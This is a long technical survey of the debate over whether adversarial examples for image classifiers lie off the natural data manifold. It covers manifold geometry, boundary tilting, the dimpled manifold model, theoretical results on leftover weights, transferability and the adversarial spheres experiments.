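# Whether Adversarial Examples Lie off the Natural Data Manifold

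## Background: adversarial examples, data manifolds and three meanings of "off the manifold"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class is the same as before. The best-known cases involve neural networks that classify images, where a person often cannot see the change. Szegedy and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2013, and researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, called the data manifold, and the change pushes an image off the manifold to places where the network had no training examples. Other researchers find errors on the manifold as well, or think that the manifold matters less than the shape of the regions into which a network divides the space. The dispute matters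 in practice because a detector that identifies attacks by their distance from normal data can miss attacks that lie close to it.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. For every pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's scale, that is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The result still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The added pattern looks nothing like a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

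A linear model computes a weighted sum of its n input values. Suppose an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmn. This effect grows with n even though each value changes by only ε, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

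An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x and succeeds if the network misclassifies x + δ and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Size depends on the norm, so a budget means little unless its norm is given. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the common L2 budget of 0.5.

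Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't search all of these perturbations, so they run strong attacks and measure the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

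The best-known attack is projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step that increases the network's loss. If a step goes outside the budget, the attack moves the point back to the nearest allowed one.

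On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under attack with a budget of 8/255. The top entry reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a further attack can lower it. The runner-up's robust accuracy was 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks and fell to 73.10% under a further attack. Such networks are robust because of adversarial training, in which the training set includes adversarial examples with their correct labels. This training also tends to reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and budget.

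### Data manifolds

A simple example of a data manifold is a curve on a sheet of paper, with every data point on the curve. The ambient dimension n is 2 because a position on the sheet takes two numbers to specify. The intrinsic dimension k is 1 because a position along the curve takes only one. At each point, the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction is perpendicular to it. The codimension, n − k, is the number of independent normal directions, which is 1 here. A curve in three-dimensional space has codimension 2, and its normal directions at each point form a plane.

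A k-dimensional manifold generalises the curve and looks like flat k-dimensional space from close enough. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data lie on or near manifolds of high codimension, which is the dimension n of the surrounding space minus k. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, work with an artificial case where the hypothesis holds by construction. Their pictures are 64 × 64 pixels, and each shows one simple shape, such as a heart, which varies in scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. So k is 4, n is 4,096 and the codimension is 4,092. Shifting the heart slightly to the left moves the picture along the manifold. Brightening a single background pixel moves it off the manifold, because no scaling, turning or shifting of the heart produces that picture.

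Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and define the data manifold as the union of these. They then consider a tube containing every point within distance ε of the data manifold. The tube has all n dimensions of the input space, however few the manifold has. A robust classifier must be correct throughout the tube, but its training data lie only on the manifold.

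Photographs come with no list of the factors that vary between them, so for them the manifold hypothesis needs evidence. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) calls the hypothesis controversial but repeats two arguments for it. The first is that small changes of contrast or brightness turn any image into closely related ones, and the second is that randomly chosen pixels practically never form a meaningful picture. The paper also estimates the manifold's dimension, k. In k dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power k, so k can be estimated from the distances between a data point and its nearest neighbours. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours were used.

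These figures are less certain than they look. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a test on 698 pictures of a sculpted face in which only the camera position (two factors) and the lighting (one) vary. The intrinsic dimension should be 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7. For the handwritten digit 1 in the MNIST collection, they ranged from about 8 to 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, which come from a network trained to remove noise from images, and adds that an earlier nearest-neighbour method gives estimates that are far too low. In November 2026, *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) still described low intrinsic dimension as "an empirical and conjectural premise". For real images, k is uncertain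 by roughly a factor of ten. It seems much more certain that k is well below n, since even 152 is under a fifth of MNIST's 784 pixels.

The same vocabulary applies inside a network. A hidden state is the vector of activations that the network computes for an input at a given layer, and the activation manifold is the set near which the hidden states of natural inputs lie at that layer. A class region contains every input that the network assigns to a class, including patterns that look like static to a person, so its shape depends on the network. An on-manifold adversarial example is one constrained to stay on the data manifold or a learned approximation of it.

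### Three claims under one phrase

Writers who say that adversarial examples are "off the manifold" may mean any of three things.

The support claim is that the input lies outside the set of inputs the data source can produce at all. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, use "off the manifold" in this sense, and they generated their own images of curves so they could check it. The check is very hard with photographs because lenses distort them and file compression leaves artefacts, and it is unclear which of these changes still count as natural.

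The density claim is the weaker claim that the input could occur but is very improbable. Goodfellow and colleagues used this wording when they wrote that classifiers fail at points that "do not have high probability in the data distribution".

The direction claim is that most of the perturbation's length runs normal to the data manifold. It concerns the perturbation itself, not the point where it ends. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that networks develop steep gradients roughly perpendicular to the image manifold, and that attacks follow them.

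These claims are often true together, but they don't have to be. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with many points near the top and hardly any near the bottom.

- Slide a point a short way along the circle into the sparse stretch at the bottom. Its density is now low, but it has not left the support, and the move was almost entirely tangential.
- Take a straight step of length 0.1 along the tangent instead. The direction is purely tangential, yet the point ends up about 0.005 outside the circle, because the circle curves away beneath it. The support claim is true here and the direction claim false.
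- Replace the circle with a tightly wound spiral. A short step along the normal can now land on the next turn, perhaps in its densest part. The direction claim is true and the other two are false.

If every measurement carries a little Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, then the support is the entire plane and no input lies outside it. Without noise, all the probability sits on a curve with zero area, so no ordinary density over the plane exists. The density claim must then refer to density along the curve, or the data must be blurred first. Real images contain sensor noise, so the strict support claim is difficult to maintain for them. People can usually defend the distance claim, that adversarial inputs lie farther from the manifold than natural inputs typically do.

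Work on hidden states tends to conflate distance from the manifold with direction of displacement. *GeoDetect* (2026), on detecting attacks against models that process images and text, assumes that clean hidden states stay within some distance α of a manifold and concludes that adversarial ones lie at least a larger distance γ away. The supporting measurement shows that adversarial hidden states have more of their energy in directions where clean ones usually have little. This is evidence about direction, and it supports the conclusion about distance only if the displacement is also large compared with the ordinary scatter of clean data.

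### What a random perturbation does

The direction claim needs a yardstick, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a small subspace.

If a random vector in n dimensions has no preferred direction, then on average k/n of its squared length lies in any fixed k-dimensional subspace, such as the tangent space of the manifold at some image, and the remaining (n − k)/n lies along normal directions. To see why, we can rotate the coordinates so that the first k axes lie in the subspace, which doesn't change the vector's distribution. The squared length is the sum of the n squared coordinates, and by symmetry each contributes an average share of 1/n. The vector is therefore about √(n/k) times as long as its projection onto the subspace.

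Shamir and colleagues used this baseline for CIFAR-10 with n = 3,072 and k = 128, which gives a share of 128/3,072, or 4.2%, and a ratio of √24, or 4.9. A typical random vector is at about 78° to the subspace, and the share for a single random vector seldom falls outside 3% to 5.5%. The square root only approximates the average ratio, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Shamir and colleagues overlook this in their derivation, but the effect is small here, since the true average ratio lies between 4.90 and 4.94. The average share is also exactly k/n for a perturbation that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by the same amount, which is the natural comparison for an L-infinity attack.

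Random noise is also nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so finding that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular does not by itself show that attacks are biased towards leaving it. Only a ratio clearly above the random-noise baseline would indicate such a bias, and a ratio below it would mean that attacks are biased towards tangent directions.

The baseline also depends on k, which is uncertain. The value 128 is the width of the bottleneck in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them, and Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high. With 26 dimensions, the top of the range that Pope and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, the share drops to 0.8% and the ratio rises to 10.9. For the MNIST digit 1, published estimates of k give ratios from 3 to 10, so a measured ratio of 5 could be above or below chance.

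The same calculation bears on the support claim. At k = 128 the normal part of a random perturbation has about 98% of its full length, so random noise moves an image about as far off a locally flat manifold as an adversarial perturbation of the same length could. Yet such noise usually doesn't change the network's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, including the one to which the network is sensitive. Being a given distance off the manifold is therefore not enough to cause an error, and any explanation based on being off the manifold also has to account for which normal directions are dangerous and why.

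### Three positions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. A network can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still be wrong right beside it, and high codimension means there are many directions in which such errors can occur. Others, drawing on experiments with two concentric spheres, argue that errors exist on the manifold itself and that even a small number of them can lie close to most natural inputs. A third group of explanations attributes adversarial examples to what the network has learned. One is that it has learned predictive features that people cannot see. Another, from Salvatore and colleagues, is that its class regions extend in about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the natural images of a class, and so pass close to every image.

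## The view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold

Training adjusts a classifier only in response to its answers on the training inputs. If those inputs all lie on a thin manifold, training doesn't penalise wrong answers just off it. People who think adversarial examples leave the manifold start from this fact, but they differ on what determines a network's behaviour in directions perpendicular to the manifold. This behaviour may be left over from the network's random initial weights, or training may use those directions because they make the training points easier to separate.

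### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, one class is at the point (1, 0) and the other is at (−1, 0). All the data lie on the x-axis, so the y direction is normal to the data. A linear classifier with weights (1, c) computes x + cy and chooses the class by the sign. It classifies both points correctly for any c, because y is 0 for both.

The boundary between the classes is the line x + cy = 0, and its distance from either point is 1/√(1 + c²). This distance falls from its maximum of 1 at c = 0 to about 0.1 at c = 10, while accuracy stays at 100%. At c = 10, the shortest perturbation from (1, 0) to the boundary moves the point about 0.01 towards the other class and about 0.1 in the y direction, so 99% of its squared length is normal to the data, compared with an average of 50% for a random direction in the plane.

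Ordinary training leaves c at its starting value, because gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, and for c that value is always 0. The weight on x grows, which gradually straightens the boundary, but the growth slows once the classifier is confident about both points. A penalty on large weights (weight decay, or L2 regularisation) would shrink c.

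The leftover weights need not be large if there are many of them. Suppose the data have 10,000 unused coordinates instead of one, each with a weight of 0.1. The distance to the boundary is then 1/√(1 + 10,000 × 0.01), which is again about 0.1. Random noise would seldom reach this boundary, though, because only the part of the noise that points along the weight vector matters. In 10,001 dimensions that part is typically a hundredth of the noise's length, so the noise would need a length of about 10 to have the same effect. A network can therefore be fragile in one direction normal to the manifold and still tolerate random noise that is almost entirely normal to it.

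### From pockets to tilted boundaries

The first explanation, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), was much vaguer. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. They placed these pockets in the manifold that the network represents, not in the data manifold. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number but have zero probability of being picked at random.

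*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) takes the comparison between adversarial examples and rational numbers literally. It describes a classifier that gives the correct sign for every irrational number and the wrong sign for every rational one. This classifier would pass any random test and still have errors right beside every test point. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why a neural network would learn such a strange rule.

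Tanay and Griffin also rejected the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples. The effect of many tiny changes on a linear classifier's score grows with the number of pixels, but the score of the unchanged image grows in proportion. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the perturbations that fooled a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also say that the resulting image is halfway between the classes.

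Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary crosses the data in the right place but is tilted, so that it lies close to the data on both sides. They measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. In the two-dimensional example, this angle is 84° when c is 10. They proved that tilting a flat boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications, as long as the tilt is less than 90°. If the data vary slightly in that direction, few classifications change. For Gaussian data whose variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of classifications.

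Tanay and Griffin attribute the worst tilting to overfitting. With weak regularisation, a classifier uses low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set, and another classifier could do at least as well with less tilt. But they also say tilting can improve accuracy when a low-variance direction carries real information about the class. Their theory sets no limit on how strong the resulting adversarial examples can be, and removing them would reduce accuracy.

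*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extended the idea to adversarial training, conjecturing that it works by removing the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. This would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks produce images closer to the data manifold.

### Class manifolds and the tube around them

Real decision boundaries and real data are curved. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell accounted for this by starting from the class manifolds and the tube of radius ε around them. A robust classifier must be correct everywhere in that tube.

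The best possible boundary is the decision axis, the set of points whose two nearest classes are equally far away. The reach is the shortest distance from the data to this axis. For two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2 and the reach is 1. Whenever ε is smaller than the reach, the decision axis classifies the whole tube correctly. A robust classifier therefore exists in this setting, and any adversarial examples are due to what the network learned, not to overlap between the classes.

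There is reason to expect a network to miss this boundary, because training can reach perfect accuracy with a much simpler one than robustness requires. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, have boundaries made of flat pieces. A triangle is enough to separate the circles of radii 1 and 3, but a boundary that is robust at ε = 0.9 has to fit between circles of radii 1.9 and 2.1, which takes at least eight sides. For spheres in n dimensions, the number of pieces needed can grow exponentially with n as ε approaches the reach.

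Adversarial training gives limited protection because it protects only a ball around each training point, and these balls can miss most of the tube. Suppose the data fill a two-dimensional square, and the training points form a grid just dense enough for their balls to cover the square. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that the balls then occupy at most about π/n of the tube's volume in n dimensions, or 0.6% in 500 dimensions.

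A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, can need far fewer training points than a method that is only guaranteed to be right within balls. A point in the tube is within ε of its own class and at least 2 × reach − ε from any other. If every point on the manifold has a training point within a distance δ, the nearest training point of the right class is at most ε + δ away. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore correct whenever δ is at most 2(reach − ε). The other method needs δ to be half as large. For flat data of dimension k, this can require at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points, or about 8,000 times as many when k is 26.

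To vary only the codimension, they placed 1,000 training points on each of the two circles and added coordinates that were always zero, which kept the reach at 1. Averaged over 20 training runs, networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. In another experiment, the classes were two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart. Even after adversarial training with a budget of 1, attacks succeeded with perturbations smaller than 1, and higher codimension made them easier. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors under the attacks they tried. This is good evidence that unused dimensions can themselves make a network fragile. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a general solution, however, since an attack designed for them succeeded on MNIST.

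The direction measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between each perturbation and the normal directions of the circles, and most were under 10°. The right-hand column below shows the share of random directions that would also fall under 10°.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of normal | Random directions within 10° of normal |
|---|---|---|
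| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 500, the attacks were close to normal slightly less often than random noise would be. At low codimension, they were close to normal more often than noise would be, but even attacks on a perfect boundary of radius 2 would be exactly normal, because the shortest path from one circle to the other is normal to both. The fall in robustness is much stronger evidence for the off-manifold view than the angles are.

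### The dimpled manifold model

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a boundary can lie close to the data, but they don't describe how training puts it there. Shamir and colleagues try to explain this. They imagine the image manifold as a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box, with red and blue training points on the sheet. In their simulations, the trained network's boundary lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the red points and just above the blue ones, rather than separating the colours with vertical walls as one might expect.

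They divide training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves from its random starting position towards the sheet. If the boundary starts well above a region of the sheet, the points of one colour are on the wrong side, and training pulls the boundary down towards them. The points of the other colour are already on the correct side and exert little force. If the boundary starts below, training pulls it up in the same way, so it ends up close to the sheet everywhere. In the slower dimpling phase, training pushes shallow dents into the boundary so that it passes each training point on the correct side.

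The dents can be shallow because the network's score changes steeply in the perpendicular direction. The same is true in the two-dimensional example, where the boundary passes a distance 1/c below the point (1, 0) and the same distance above (−1, 0), so a larger c gives shallower dents. According to Shamir and colleagues, networks develop these large perpendicular gradients during training because a gently bending boundary is easier to fit than one with sharp turns.

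This view explains several facts about adversarial examples. The perturbations are small because the dents in the decision boundary are shallow, so the boundary is close to each image. An image of a cat can have a neighbour that the network labels "guacamole" because the space on the other side of the manifold is full of patterns with that label, none of which look like guacamole. Robustness reduces accuracy because it needs deeper dents, which force the boundary to turn more sharply between neighbouring points of different classes. Once adversarial training has made the dents deep enough, the easiest route across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, which would explain why perturbations against robust networks often look like the target class.

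The model's explanation for why ordinary perturbations look like noise is less convincing, because the noisy look comes partly from the attacker's choice of norm. Shamir and colleagues point out that a random unit vector perpendicular to the direction of guacamole images typically has a size of about 1/√n in each of its n coordinates. For CIFAR-10 that is about 0.018, which would look like faint static. When they compared norms, however, they found that perturbations with a limited L2 length tend to follow the outline of the object. The even static appears under the L-infinity norm, because those attacks change nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, however little the pixel matters to the network.

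Evidence for the two phases comes mainly from small artificial cases. Shamir and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units on points along a line in two dimensions and on points in a plane in three dimensions. In both cases, the boundary moved close to the data in the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and then bent around the points. With CIFAR-10 and a much larger network, the average distance from test images to the boundary also fell quickly and then fluctuated. However, the distance was already small before training, because in high dimensions a random boundary is likely to pass close to the data anyway. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with clinging but doesn't show that clinging brings the boundary near the data. Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks on real images with random noise and interpreted an experiment with mislabelled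 training images geometrically.

### What has been proved for flat data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the off-manifold account for a simple case in which the data lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace of an n-dimensional space. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and its output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by a fixed weight of +1/√m or −1/√m. Training changes only the weights of the hidden units.

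As in the two-dimensional example, each training step changes a hidden unit's weight vector by some combination of training inputs. The inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. With the standard starting scale, this part has a squared length of about (n − k)/n, which is close to 1 when the codimension is high. These random parts add up across the active units. If a is the share of hidden units that are active for a given input, the gradient of the output in the normal directions has a length of at least √(a(n − k)/2n), with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(n − k)/16). With half the units active and k much smaller than n, the lower bound on the length is about 0.5.

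A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation directly, using the leftover weights of every hidden unit, active or not. The perturbation has the same direction for every input in the subspace, except that its sign flips between the two classes. Its required length is proportional to the network's output at that input.

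This second theorem applies only to very small networks. It requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²n), which allows at most eight hidden units at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their proof technique, and the result about the gradient has no such condition. The perturbation is also guaranteed to be small only asymptotically. For inputs near the boundary, their estimate of its length grows like log²(n), while the input's length grows like √n. At n = 3,072 these are about 65 and 55, ignoring constants, so the theorem does not guarantee that the perturbation would be invisible on an image of that size.

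Under this theory, initializing the hidden weights at a smaller scale should make a network more robust, because it reduces the normal gradient proportionally. If the weights' standard deviation is 1/(n√2) instead of the usual 1/√n, the gradient is at most 1/√n, and an adversarial perturbation must be about as large as the input itself. Weight decay should have a similar effect because it multiplies the perpendicular weights by a constant slightly below 1 at every step, and the training data produce no gradient to counteract this.

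Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, dividing the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors. They then attacked 200 points. As the factor grew, unrestricted attacks and attacks confined to directions normal to the subspace needed larger perturbations, while the perturbations needed for attacks confined to the subspace hardly changed. Because the experiment directly altered the weights left over from initialization, it is the clearest evidence that these weights can cause adversarial examples.

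Melamed and colleagues' explanation conflicts with the dimpled manifold model. Shamir and colleagues say that networks develop steep perpendicular gradients because these make training easier. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, training never changes the perpendicular weights, and the boundary is close to the data because of the initial weights. These explanations can't both give the main cause in the same network, and they imply different remedies. If the gradients are left over from initialization, then smaller starting weights or enough weight decay should remove them without reducing accuracy.

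The leftover account is probably incomplete for real images. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% is spread over the other 2,856 directions, so training inputs have small components there and training can change the corresponding weights. Szegedy and colleagues used weight decay throughout their MNIST experiments and still found adversarial examples for every network. In their linear classifiers, raising the penalty from 0.0001 to 1 increased the average size of the perturbation needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. A penalty that strong also shrinks useful weights, so the loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the fragile directions were useful. But if the penalty were only removing leftovers, one would expect it to improve robustness without raising the error.

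### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation made for one network also causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations made for one network caused the other to misclassify 5.9% of test images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the error rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

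Leftover weights can't easily explain the 43%. Two networks that start from independent random weights have unrelated leftovers, and in hundreds of dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. A perturbation along one network's leftover direction should therefore do very little to the other. The dimpled manifold model doesn't fully explain transfer either. Shamir and colleagues call it the main remaining open problem and hope that the common shape of the image manifold will help explain it. But even if two networks' boundaries lie close to the same manifold, one network might place cats above it and the other below. For attacks to transfer, both networks must also place each class on the same side.

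*A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Chen and Liu, 2023) partly explains how moving an input off the manifold can change a network's answer. It models a two-class network's output as the product of two factors. The sign of the first indicates which class the input is closer to. The second is (r − D)/(r + D), where D is the input's distance from the manifold and r is fixed. This factor is 1 on the manifold, 0 at distance r and negative beyond that, so the network's answer reverses once the input is more than r away.

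Suppose the attacker's own network and the target share this distance factor, and the attacker's network wrongly labels an image of a cat "dog". When the attacker moves the image just beyond r, the network's label changes to "cat". The target, which had labeled the original image correctly, changes from "cat" to "dog" at the same point. Chen and Liu prove that under these assumptions every adversarial example transfers, provided the original image lies in a region whose labels the attacker's network has learned, even if it learned them wrongly. This matches an earlier experimental finding by Papernot and colleagues that inaccurate networks can still produce effective attacks.

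Chen and Liu also relate the limits of such attacks to the curvature of the manifold. If the manifold is nearly flat on the scale of r, a step along the normal takes the input steadily farther from it, and every natural input has an adversarial example nearby as long as r is within the budget. If the manifold folds back on itself, the same step may bring the input close to another part of the manifold, so that it never gets a distance r away. Chen and Liu think this helps to explain why transferred attacks fail so often. Their result is weaker for ReLU networks that only approximate their model, where the target's confidence must fall but its answer may stay the same.

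The main weakness is that the shared distance factor builds in much of what needs explaining. It also makes the classifier equally sensitive to every normal direction, so random noise slightly longer than r would reverse the answer nearly every time. Real networks don't behave like this, as the MNIST experiments with noise showed. Chen and Liu prove that a more flexible version of their model can imitate the adversarial examples of any perfectly accurate classifier, but the transfer theorem doesn't cover that version. A theory of transfer still has to explain why separately trained networks are sensitive to the same few normal directions out of thousands.

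## The view that errors lie on the manifold itself: adversarial spheres and concentration of measure

Real networks misclassify some ordinary test inputs, but most off-manifold explanations assume a network that classifies points on the manifold correctly and fails at points just off it. In high dimensions, errors that cover a tiny share of a manifold can still lie close to almost every point on it, so an attacker may not need to leave the manifold to find one.

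### Two concentric spheres

Testing this idea requires a manifold with an exact description, which photographs lack. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely. A point's class depends only on its distance from the origin, so it is easy to check whether a perturbed point is still on the manifold and has the same true class.

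"Adversarial Spheres" describes a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere. The researchers then searched for errors on the spheres using a form of projected gradient descent. After each step of 0.01, the attack rescales the point to its original length to keep it on the sphere, and it stops at the first error. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

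The attack in "Adversarial Spheres" was also allowed to continue past the first error to find the worst errors. In the plane through the origin and two of these errors, the network misclassified the entire circle where the plane cuts the outer sphere. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

None of the three off-manifold claims holds for these errors. They are in the support and exactly as probable as any other point on the sphere, and over 99% of the squared length of a 0.18 step is tangential. However, the attack could move points only along the sphere, so the experiment shows that nearby on-manifold errors exist, not that an unrestricted attack would produce them. A distance of 0.18 is also not small compared with the gap between the classes. The best possible boundary has a radius of 1.15, so an attacker who can leave the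 inner sphere can change even a perfect classifier's answer by moving a point 0.15 outwards.

### The quadratic network

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors they could analyse exactly. It has one hidden layer of units that square their inputs. In suitably rotated coordinates, its output is α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1, and it assigns a point to the outer sphere if the output is positive. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√αᵢ from the origin along axis i.

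The network classifies every point correctly only if this ellipsoid fits between the spheres. Each semi-axis 1/√αᵢ must then be between 1 and R = 1.3, which means every coefficient αᵢ must be between 1/R², about 0.59, and 1. If any coefficient is above 1, the boundary cuts into the inner sphere, and if any is below 0.59, it extends beyond the outer sphere.

With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples on the spheres. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. For this second network, Gilmer and colleagues report 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ in the main text, but 394 and 10⁻¹¹ in a figure caption. A later passage gives 80% and 10⁻¹¹, which roughly matches the caption, since 394 is 79% of 500. The numbers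 could come from two training runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. At either rate, errors are far too rare for random testing to find.

Such a network can be accurate because a random point's squared length is spread fairly evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the output depends mainly on the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2. All are out of range, but their average is 0.8. The sum of the squared terms is about 0.8 for a typical point on the inner sphere and 1.35 for one on the outer sphere, on the correct sides of the threshold of 1. Under the normal approximation Gilmer and colleagues used, the error rate is below one in a trillion on both spheres. Yet the network misclassifies any point where the inner sphere meets an axis with a coefficient of 1.2.

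Ordinary training does not reliably correct this. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with every coefficient in range, its average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. The training objective rewards confidence on typical points, and errors this rare hardly affect it.

### Why rare errors can be close to almost everything

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit on how far a classifier's errors can be from an average point. The limit applies to any classifier of the spheres that gets a share p of the inner sphere right, where p is at least one half.

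The average distance from points on the sphere to the nearest error depends on how the errors are arranged. In 1977, Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved an isoperimetric inequality, which relates the size of a set to the size of its boundary or surroundings. It shows that, among all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap (the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut) has the greatest average distance from the sphere's points.

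The n squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. For large n, a single coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that covers a share 1 − p of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Most points have a height close to 0, so they need to rise by about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n to enter the cap. No other arrangement puts errors farther away on average, so this is also roughly the largest average distance to an error that any classifier can have.

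In 500 dimensions, √n is 22.4. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the limit is about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million, Φ⁻¹(p) is 5.20 and the limit is about 0.23. Improving accuracy therefore raises the limit on the distance very slowly. Doubling the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area ends 79° from the equator. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area extends to within 6° of the equator, and nearly all of the sphere's area is close to the equator.

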